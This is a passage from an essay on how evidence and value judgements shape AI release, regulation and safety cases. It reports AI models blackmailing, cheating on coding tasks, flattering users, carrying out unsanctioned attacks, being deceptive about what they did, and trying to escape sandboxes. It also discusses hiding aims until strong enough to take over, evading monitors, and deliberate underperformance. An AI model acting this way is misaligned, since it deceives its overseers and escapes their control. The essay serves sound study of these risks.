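This is the same as saying that q must be below D / (D + L).

Now suppose two people both count a needless delay as a loss of 1, but one thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad and the other thinks 100 times.

| | Expected loss from release | Expected loss from delay | Highest acceptable q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release error 20 times as bad | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | 4.8% | Release |
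| Release error 100 times as bad | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | 1.0% | Delay |

They agree about the tests and the probability but still reach opposite decisions. Part of their disagreement may be factual. An economist could estimate what three months without the model would cost, and an epidemiologist could estimate how many people an outbreak would kill. But they must also weigh those deaths against the benefits to people an earlier release would have helped, and research can't determine how they should do that.

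More testing can still settle the disagreement. Suppose the model passes another assessment, one that would catch 60 per cent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. This lowers q from 2 to 0.8 per cent, and both people should now release. If the tests had instead raised q to 10 per cent, both should delay. Their difference in values matters only while q lies between 1 and 4.8 per cent. When a capability is plainly absent, or plainly present and very dangerous, people with quite different values can agree on what to do. For rare, severe harms, though, testing may be unable to bring q below this middle range, because the acceptable probability is so low.

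The calculation also assumes that minimizing expected loss is the right goal. Another rule, called minimax, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applied directly to this choice, minimax favors delay whatever the probability of danger, because delay can lose at most 1. Many people would find this excessive if the chance of danger were one in a billion, but sensible if nobody could estimate the chance.

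Companies don't apply a common standard either, so two of them may both call a risk acceptable while tolerating very different amounts of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved problems how to make developers' criteria for accepting risk consistent enough for outsiders to compare.

### Could evaluators just report the probability?

One could argue that the evaluators' job ends when they report "2 per cent", and that everything after that is politics. Jeffrey (1956) made this reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If so, a laboratory that only accepts or rejects the batch must get one of these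 decisions wrong. If it reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide. Jeffrey concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all.

Rudner had already answered an earlier version of this idea. He argued that a scientist who states that the probability is 2 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2 per cent. She could be wrong, and she had to decide when she had checked enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that Rudner's objection was among the weightiest against his own view and that the difficulties might be fatal to it, though he thought they couldn't rescue Rudner's view either.

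Jeffrey seems right about how to report results. An evaluation has many users, and a verdict of "safe" hides the trade-off from all of them. Hong and colleagues reported their success rates, intervals and probabilities, so a reader who dislikes the 5 per cent standard can apply another. METR similarly published three time horizons for one model, each based on a different way of treating cheating.

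But a reported probability still depends on earlier choices. Somebody has decided which answers were harmful, which runs to exclude and which threat to study, and the regulator who receives the number may never learn that these choices existed. This is Douglas's main objection to leaving values to the users of science, and it doesn't depend on Rudner's claim that stating a probability means accepting it. Douglas adds that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share the ordinary duty to think about the foreseeable results of being wrong. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, but accepts that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument for it.

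In practice the two positions are closer than they look. Evaluators can report probabilities along with the choices behind them and the results under other reasonable choices. They can't list every choice, but those that would change a release decision are usually few enough to report.

### How long should policy wait for evidence?

When governments decide whether to regulate AI, they can burden a harmless technology or fail to restrain a dangerous one. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they use to justify "highly committal" action on AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to empirical evidence that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

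There is a good case for evidence-based policy, because a strict rule aimed at the wrong risk imposes a heavy burden and protects nobody. Its supporters often ask about marginal risk, the harm that AI adds to what people could already do without it. In Hong's trial, for example, five people with only the internet completed the core tasks. Counting successes in the AI group alone would have made the models look responsible for something that novices could sometimes do anyway.

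Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can stop people from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986.

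They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which argued for decades that scientific uncertainty justified doing nothing. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that any particular demand for evidence is unreasonable, since someone acting in good faith can ask for the same study as a lobbyist.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do their work, and can require them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that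 it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, all of which can be adopted before anyone has established a particular risk.

The formula for releasing a model explains why this makes sense. In the policy case, D is the cost of a needless rule and L is the harm from failing to regulate a real danger, so a government should act once the probability of danger exceeds D / (D + L). If a registration rule costs 1 and the harm would be 1,000, a probability of 0.1 per cent is enough. If a ban costs 200, the probability has to be nearly 17 per cent. This assumes that each rule would prevent the harm, which registration alone wouldn't, so the real gap between the two thresholds is smaller. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is plausible for a large company filling in a form. Fifteen such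 duties together would cost more, and their main evidence that the burden is light is that big developers have already promised to do some of the work.

The two sides agree on much of what governments should do next. Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable and acknowledge that the 2024 article also asked for a registry, evaluation, red-teaming, incident reporting and monitoring, but they object that it gave regulators no definite part in these. In 2025, the same researchers and a few others became more specific, recommending that governments require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also warned that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation.

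They still disagree about how much proof to demand before governments restrict what developers may build or release. Rudner's argument suggests that no single standard is right for every restriction. A rule that imposes little burden and is easily reversed needs less evidence than a permanent ban. Both need less evidence if the harm they would prevent is as severe as a pandemic.

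## Can evidence from today's systems settle claims about future ones?

Governments have to decide how to treat AI systems that nobody has built yet. Evaluators can't test those systems, so they have to test today's and extrapolate. People disagree most about extrapolating to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some think the mostly helpful behaviour of current models is the best evidence we have of what a superintelligence would do. Others think it is hardly evidence at all, because a superintelligence would have options that no current model has.

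### A fraudster with an excellent record

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. He attacks the first view in his dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) with a story about an investment fund. In the story, everyone who took money out of Bernie Bankman's fund after two years got back 144 per cent of what they had put in. The fund's spokesperson concludes that the next investors will get 144 per cent too, calls this an empirical prediction, and dismisses doubts as mere theory.

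Another character, the Epistemologist, separates what people have observed from what they infer. People have observed that past investors got 144 per cent, but not that the next investors will, or that the first claim implies the second. Anyone who predicts the same return for the next investors assumes that implication and has to defend it by argument. Someone who predicts that they will lose their money relies on a different assumption and has to defend it the same way.

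The Epistemologist then asks what could have caused the payouts. Bankman may be earning 20 per cent a year by investing well, or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money. A fraudster has good reason to pay the early investors, since their success attracts more. Both explanations predict the same payouts, so the payouts can't help us choose between them. We have to use other knowledge, such as how hard it is for anyone to earn 20 per cent every year.

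The spokesperson also complains that the fraud theory is unfalsifiable. He says the fund will certainly pay out in two years, whereas the Epistemologist says only that it might have collapsed by then. Yudkowsky replies that the next toss of a coin could disprove the claim that it always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, and that this is no reason to believe that coins found in the street always land heads. If one coin in a thousand has two heads, a coin that lands heads five times in a row still has only about a 3 per cent chance of being two-headed.

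A third character, the Scientist, still feels it is more empirical to expect the future to be like the past. Yudkowsky partly agrees. Physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for a century, and it would be foolish to predict a different one next year. The electron has no known parts, and physicists know of nothing else that bears on the question. But a fund has hidden workings, and people know a lot about funds. Even the Scientist doesn't expect Bankman's returns to survive a nuclear war, so he already limits his extrapolation to some context, and choosing that context takes theory.

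The spokesperson's argument has the same form as the argument that current models haven't tried to wipe out humanity, so future ones won't either. Yudkowsky sketches stages that AI might pass through. In the early ones, models are too simple to plan against anyone. In a later one, a model knows what its developers want to see and shows it to them. In the last, it calculates that it would win a fight and starts one. Users would see friendly behaviour in the early stages whether or not the last stage was coming.

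The dialogue is right that every prediction needs a link between past and future, but its spokesperson's argument is too easy to refute. In a review below the dialogue, a reader reported searching for people who argued this way about AI in 2024 and finding none. A sensible empiricist would look at more than Bankman's payouts, notice that most people who promised such returns in the past were frauds, and decline to invest.

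Yudkowsky could reply that she needed some theory to decide which past cases to compare with this one. He accepts such comparisons only when there is just one defensible set of cases and the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. Superintelligence meets neither condition, so it is hard for anyone to forecast from past cases, including people who compare AI developers to fraudsters.

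### Testing before it matters

Showing that AI is like the fund requires a reason to think later systems would behave differently. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give one in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" begins when it could do so. They argue that engineers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After, on the first try. Adler's review of the book contrasts this with early aviation, where colleagues could carry on after a pilot crashed.

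Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine testing a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. In the town, Bob knows that people are watching and can still remove him, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do if he commanded an army.

Researchers could try to learn how a future AI would behave by fooling a current one into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI researchers can fool is less capable than the dangerous one. They add that the fooled AI sees a fake option, while the dangerous AI would have found a real one and understood it in detail. With a good theory of how AI systems think, researchers might reproduce the dangerous AI's state of mind in the laboratory. But that theory would not have been tested on a superintelligent system, and a system may change a great deal as it reaches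 that level.

Their best historical example is Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for a very long time but fails at speeds close to that of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. A team that relied on Newton's laws to deliver a cargo at such a speed would have failed, despite the large amount of evidence supporting those laws.

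All this establishes only that the gap between Before and After could matter. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes the reply that the two situations differ but may be alike in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Newton's theory also worked in many places where nobody had tested it, including the outer planets. To expect failure, we need some reason to think that gaining power makes a relevant difference, as approaching the speed of light does for Newton's theory.

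### The case for staying close to the data

Empiricists hold that we learn how the world works from experience. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we can't work out what causes what by reasoning alone, and that we learn it by seeing similar things happen. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so someone who reasons from the idea of a very intelligent agent to the conclusion that everyone will die is making a claim about cause and effect with little to check it against.

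Long arguments are especially risky for this reason, and Hume warned practical people not to connect too long a chain of consequences. If an argument has six independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 26 per cent. The conclusion can be more likely than that, because other arguments might also support it, but the low figure is a good reason to be less sure of it. Hume's point also applies to people who are sure that superintelligence would be safe, because they have no experience of it either.

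Anthropic took a moderate position of this kind in its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company wrote that it had found even the near future of AI very hard to predict, and that predicting the safety of later systems without experiments seemed harder still. It also accepted that some frightening problems might appear only in very advanced systems. It therefore planned to prepare for several possibilities and adjust its plans as evidence came in.

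The harshest empiricist criticism comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the outcome. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about today's systems, and say that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer one. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

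Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of friendly AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. She may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The story of Bankman's fund has the same form, because good behaviour again fits both an innocent explanation and a sinister one. We trust the colleague and distrust the fund because of what we know about colleagues and funds. Neither story can show whether an AI model is more like the colleague or the fund.

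Barnett and colleagues give three reasons to think AI resembles the colleague. One is that millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone.

The second reason concerns training, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to evolution. Evolution selected for having offspring and produced creatures that like ice cream. But evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts all of a model's parameters directly. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to how a child learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

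This is a good objection to the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't show that developers have fine control. They usually choose which outputs to reward, and the training procedure then adjusts billions of parameters, with results that can still surprise them.

The third reason is that developers can find faults and fix them. According to Barnett and colleagues, OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it. They expect this to continue because there are many levels of power between a powerless AI and one that could defeat humanity. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in between, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. There would be time for faults to show up in AI systems with that much power.

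Newer models don't always behave better, however. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. An optimist can reply that the simulated attacks harmed nobody and that OpenAI can now work on the problem. This reply works for faults that people can observe. But if a system hid its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, developers might find nothing to fix in the period before that, however long it lasted.

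### Does a theory of catastrophe risk anything?

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining every observation after the fact. In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident that they think support their theory that AI has "alien drives". These include a Claude model blackmailing people, another cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT flattering its users. But they think friendly behaviour is little evidence of friendly motives, because developers trained the models to produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that the incidents look human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter too.

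If certain incidents would be evidence for a theory, probability theory requires their absence to be evidence against it, though perhaps weaker evidence. Suppose the chance that such incidents would have happened by now is 20 per cent if the theory of alien drives is true and 5 per cent if its rival is true. If they happen, the odds on the theory rise fourfold. If they hadn't happened, the odds would have fallen by about a sixth, because the chance of no incidents was 80 per cent under the theory and 95 per cent under its rival, and 80 divided by 95 is about 0.84.

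If bad behaviour supports a theory, then good behaviour has to count against it, though perhaps only a little. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say, as they do, that friendliness is weak evidence, but not that it is no evidence at all.

The same rule applies to their opponents. A person who takes years of friendly behaviour as a sign of safety must also take serious misconduct as a sign of danger. If she explains away each incident as human-like, or as a fault the next version will fix, no observation can count against her view either.

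To make progress, the two sides need to predict different things about systems that people will soon be able to test. Someone who expects alien drives might predict that a fault removed by training will come back in larger models, while someone who trusts gradual improvement might predict that the repair will last. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents developed ways of reducing ten faults, including deception, and the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is some evidence for the second prediction, but the larger model was still far from being able to take over anything, and researchers already knew what the ten faults were.

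The coin example shows that a theory may be true even if nobody could refute it before the disaster it predicts. But that doesn't justify high confidence in the theory. If nothing we observe in the next few years could count against a prediction of catastrophe, those observations can't do much to support it either, so its high probability must rest on something else. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that it rests only on thought experiments and unexamined premises.

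The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more sympathetic. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that current events now supply endless real examples of what used to be abstract arguments, but he is still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. His position is reasonable, because the evidence favours their theory but doesn't come close to establishing it.

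### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton's account of induction explains why arguments about method don't settle this. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Both have the same form, but the first is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on a few measurements, while the second is weak.

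The difference arises because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Norton calls a fact that licenses an inference its material postulate. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes this licence as a reason to believe that the observed sample represents the whole population, within a narrow margin of error.

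Norton concludes that "All induction is local." A universal rule that we may generalise within any uniform group would still require us to learn facts about each group, to find out whether it is uniform in the right way. Even the rule that samples of an element share a melting point has exceptions, since sulphur comes in forms with different melting points.

On this account, the number of friendly conversations people have had with AI matters less than whether AI models are more like bismuth or more like wax. An optimist has to supply facts showing that today's models represent later ones in whatever makes them behave well. She might show, for example, that training produces the same motives in small and large models, and that those motives stay the same when a model gains power. A pessimist can't just say that a system's behaviour might change once it can win, and has to supply facts showing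 that it will. The story of Bob persuades people because they know what power has done to other human beings, and somebody would have to establish the corresponding fact about AI.

Norton recommends reducing the risk in an induction by learning more facts, because each new fact can support inferences that nobody could safely make before. A study of how motives change as models grow could provide such facts, but another million friendly conversations probably couldn't, because both sides of the debate already expect conversations like these.

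Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism*, agrees with older empiricists that only experience can tell us about contingent facts (facts that could have been otherwise). But he rejects their view that all we learn from experience is the content of the experience itself. Astronomers, for example, infer the positions of planets from light and dark patches on photographs, then infer a law of gravity from many such positions. So an empiricist may accept a conclusion about a system that nobody has built, as long as observation supports every step of the reasoning. The spokesperson was wrong to reject all such reasoning, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask what supports each step.

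Some philosophers think Norton gives facts too large a role. *The Facts of the Matter* argues that the main disputes about induction depend on judgements about what its standards and aims should be. The same is true of AI, because Rudner's argument implies that no fact about training settles how much support a prediction of extinction needs before governments act on it.

### One table, three forecasts

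Even an extrapolation from clean numbers needs a licence. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, at 320 minutes. It also estimated how fast the horizon of the leading models was doubling, and the answer depended on where it started counting. If the doubling time is d days, the horizon after t days is:

H(t) = 320 × 2^(t/d) minutes

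| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

After one year, the fastest forecast is nearly five times the slowest. After two years, the forecasts range from less than two weeks of full-time work to about forty weeks.

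A forecaster can't tell from the data which row to use. A trend that starts in 2024 reflects recent methods but rests on fewer models, while one that starts in 2019 includes methods that developers have since abandoned. A statistician could test whether progress sped up around 2024, but if it did, she would have to find out why before she could say whether the faster rate will last. If developers achieved it by spending more on training each year, for example, it may last only as long as their budgets keep growing.

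METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 20 per cent would reduce the fastest one-year forecast from 93 to 74 hours and the slowest from 19 to 15. The correction is worth making, but the choice of starting year changes the forecast far more.

Later measurements haven't settled which row was right. For June 2026, seven months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the slowest trend gives about 11 hours and the fastest about 28. Of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that month, the one that counts cheating as failure is almost exactly on the slowest trend, and the other two are far above the fastest. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need longer tasks to check most of the forecasts in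 the table.

### Can anyone falsify the scaling hypothesis?

Many forecasts of AI progress rest on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) divides the hypothesis into two claims.

The weak claim concerns test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data that it hasn't seen, such as the next word of a text. If C is the computing power used in training, the claim is that loss falls according to a power law:

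L = a × C^(−k)

In the studies Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite, k is between about 0.07 and 0.35. If k is 0.1, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 21 per cent. People can easily check this relationship by training a larger model and measuring its loss. If the loss stopped falling, the claim would be false. Engineers already rely on the relationship when they use small models to plan large ones.

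The strong claim is that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can falsify this, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model can't do something, a supporter can always say that the next one will. Critics make a similar complaint about predictions of doom, and anyone who rejects those predictions as unfalsifiable should be just as wary of this claim, which many optimists make.

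Researchers usually get from the weak claim to the strong one by arguing that a model can predict text very well only if it has learned something about the world that produced the text. Some experiments support this. For instance, a language model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board and used it to choose its moves. On Norton's account, this kind of fact could justify a forecast, though a board game is much simpler than the world.

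Some sudden jumps in ability may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model must get ten symbols right to solve a problem, and its chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. If its accuracy per symbol rises from 70 to 80 to 90 to 99 per cent, the share of problems it solves rises from 3 to 11 to 35 to 90 per cent. A researcher who tracks only solved problems sees the ability appear almost from nowhere, but could have anticipated it by tracking accuracy per symbol.

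Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore advise researchers to use several measures and to register their predictions before training the model. A prediction such as "a model with ten times the computing power will solve at least half of these problems" can be proved wrong. The strong claim may well be true, but until its supporters make such predictions, it is little help in deciding what to prepare for.

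### How have the forecasts turned out?

Many people have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The low score in 2025 did not mean that such problems would remain too hard for AI for years.

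The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The errors can explain only a small part of the rise, because even if 42 per cent of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect model would still have scored 58 per cent.

Experts seem to be making the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

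Other forecasts were much too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the new code at Anthropic, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Amodei was right about the direction but somewhat early, even for a company with a strong incentive to use its own model.

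Predictions of catastrophe have failed too. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus's fear of overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, and recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. Y2K is hard to judge because programmers spent years fixing the bug after people warned about it, and a warning that prevents a disaster looks wrong afterward.

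People remember striking failures, so a list like this can't show how often forecasters are wrong or in which direction. But the forecasts that underestimated progress seem to have mostly concerned test scores, while those that overestimated it mostly concerned jobs and events in the world. That fits the evidence that models often do worse in use than in tests. If the pattern is real, forecasts of AI's effects on the world that rely on benchmark scores should allow for delays, and forecasts of the scores themselves should allow for faster progress than expected.

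Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for not foreseeing today's language models or how easy it would be to make them friendly. This is fair evidence about their judgement. But Shariatmadari points out that a person can be overconfident and inconsistent, and repeatedly predict doom, and still be right this time. A forecaster's record is a good guide to her next forecast when the new question resembles the old ones. There are now many scored forecasts about benchmarks, but nobody on either side has a record of predicting what a superintelligence will do.

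## What evidence do developers and regulators use besides tests?

Developers must decide whether to train and release their next model long before anyone can know what a superintelligence would do. When test results are not enough to decide, they also rely on written safety arguments, incident records, reports from outsiders and a lot of judgement. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is a well-documented example.

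### What OpenAI measured and what it judged

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could create new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

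In early August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. Because its tests had not excluded the Critical level, the company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, added monitoring, and paused any work with the model that didn't meet the stricter rules. That makes sense if a few weeks of needless precautions would do much less harm than running a dangerous model in a badly secured system.

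In early September, OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level. The Indian Express article *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This score couldn't have justified the classification, because ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. The stronger evidence came from expert-led tests, in which Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and built a working attack from them. Somebody still had to judge that the browser was well protected and that Astra had needed little enough human help. But few people would dispute those judgements given this result, so testing came close to settling the classification.

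The decision to release Astra depended much more on judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The public version of Astra refuses requests for working exploits. Testers can measure how often these refusals hold, but not how often they must hold to be sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are needed, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people belong to OpenAI, which loses money and ground to competitors when it delays a model.

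InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the model's system card reports a substantial decline in monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI released Astra anyway, so it must have judged the remaining safeguards sufficient.

Whether a risk can be measured also affects whether it gets this treatment. OpenAI formally tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A severe risk can therefore have no formal thresholds because nobody knows how to measure it. In 2025, OpenAI set aside several risks for research because they didn't yet meet all five criteria, including models that deliberately underperform or undermine safeguards. These two risks would also do the most to make other test results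 unreliable.

OpenAI doesn't always need a threshold to stop a release, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which the company's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI had measured how the two models ranked, which is usually more reliable than an absolute score. It still had to use judgment to decide that a model somewhat worse than one already on sale should not be released.

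### Building a safety case

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning in writing so that critics can look for places where it fails. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It has a main claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so the main claim always includes a value judgement.

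OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

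Suppose a developer argues that it may continue such a run because its agents are very unlikely to damage anyone else's systems.

| Link in the argument | Evidence | Does testing support it? | A critic's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents rarely try to leave the sandbox | 150 attempts in 10,000 test runs | Yes, for runs like the tests | Agents may try more often on harder tasks, or behave better when they recognise a test |
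| The sandbox stops almost all attempts | It stopped 990 of 1,000 practice attacks | Partly | A later version of the model may find a way out that this one missed |
| Monitors catch the rest in time | They caught 90 of 100 planted escapes | Partly | Real escapes may be harder to notice |
| There is no other serious way for the run to do harm | A threat model and a search for omissions | Very little | Nobody considered agents working together |
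| The remaining risk is acceptable | A policy set in advance | No | The people at risk had no say in it |

If the first three figures hold for the real run, 100,000 runs of the agents would produce 1,500 attempts, of which 15 would get out of the sandbox and one or two would go undetected. But an agent that can get out of the sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors miss half of such agents instead of a tenth, seven or eight would go undetected. The assumption about the monitors is visible in the safety case, so a critic can ask the developer to test them on agents that have already got out of the sandbox.

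The attempt rate in the example is real. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The figure alone doesn't show whether the model is safe to use, because that also depends on the other links.

OpenAI's guidelines mostly concern the first three links and don't cover deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the measures: developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, track whether models recognise tests, attack their own sandboxes, keep records that nobody can alter, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically.

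The fourth link is the hardest to support because listing dangers doesn't establish that none are missing. OpenAI asks for a statement of the remaining risks and for written dissents, in which staff imagine how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve. Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines, but he worries about relying on a list for safety and doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This is a fair objection to treating the list as proof, though a written list at least lets critics see what it omits.

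### A case written after the decision

People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that the work became largely a matter of paperwork.

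AI developers face the same temptation. When a company writes a case for continuing a training run, it has already paid for part of the run, and its staff know which answer their managers want. They can find evidence for each step of the argument and stop looking when they have enough.

The value of an approval as evidence depends on how often the reviewers would approve an unsafe run. Suppose one run in ten is unsafe and reviewers approve 95 per cent of the safe ones. If they also approve 90 per cent of the unsafe ones, their approval lowers the chance that a run is unsafe only from 10 to 9.5 per cent. If they approve 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, the chance falls to 3.4 per cent. The written case could look equally thorough in both situations.

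OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to release. A developer can make such approval more informative by setting its thresholds before it sees the results and by giving critics the power to stop a run. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also some evidence that its reviewers can reject a model.

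### Can mathematics replace the test?

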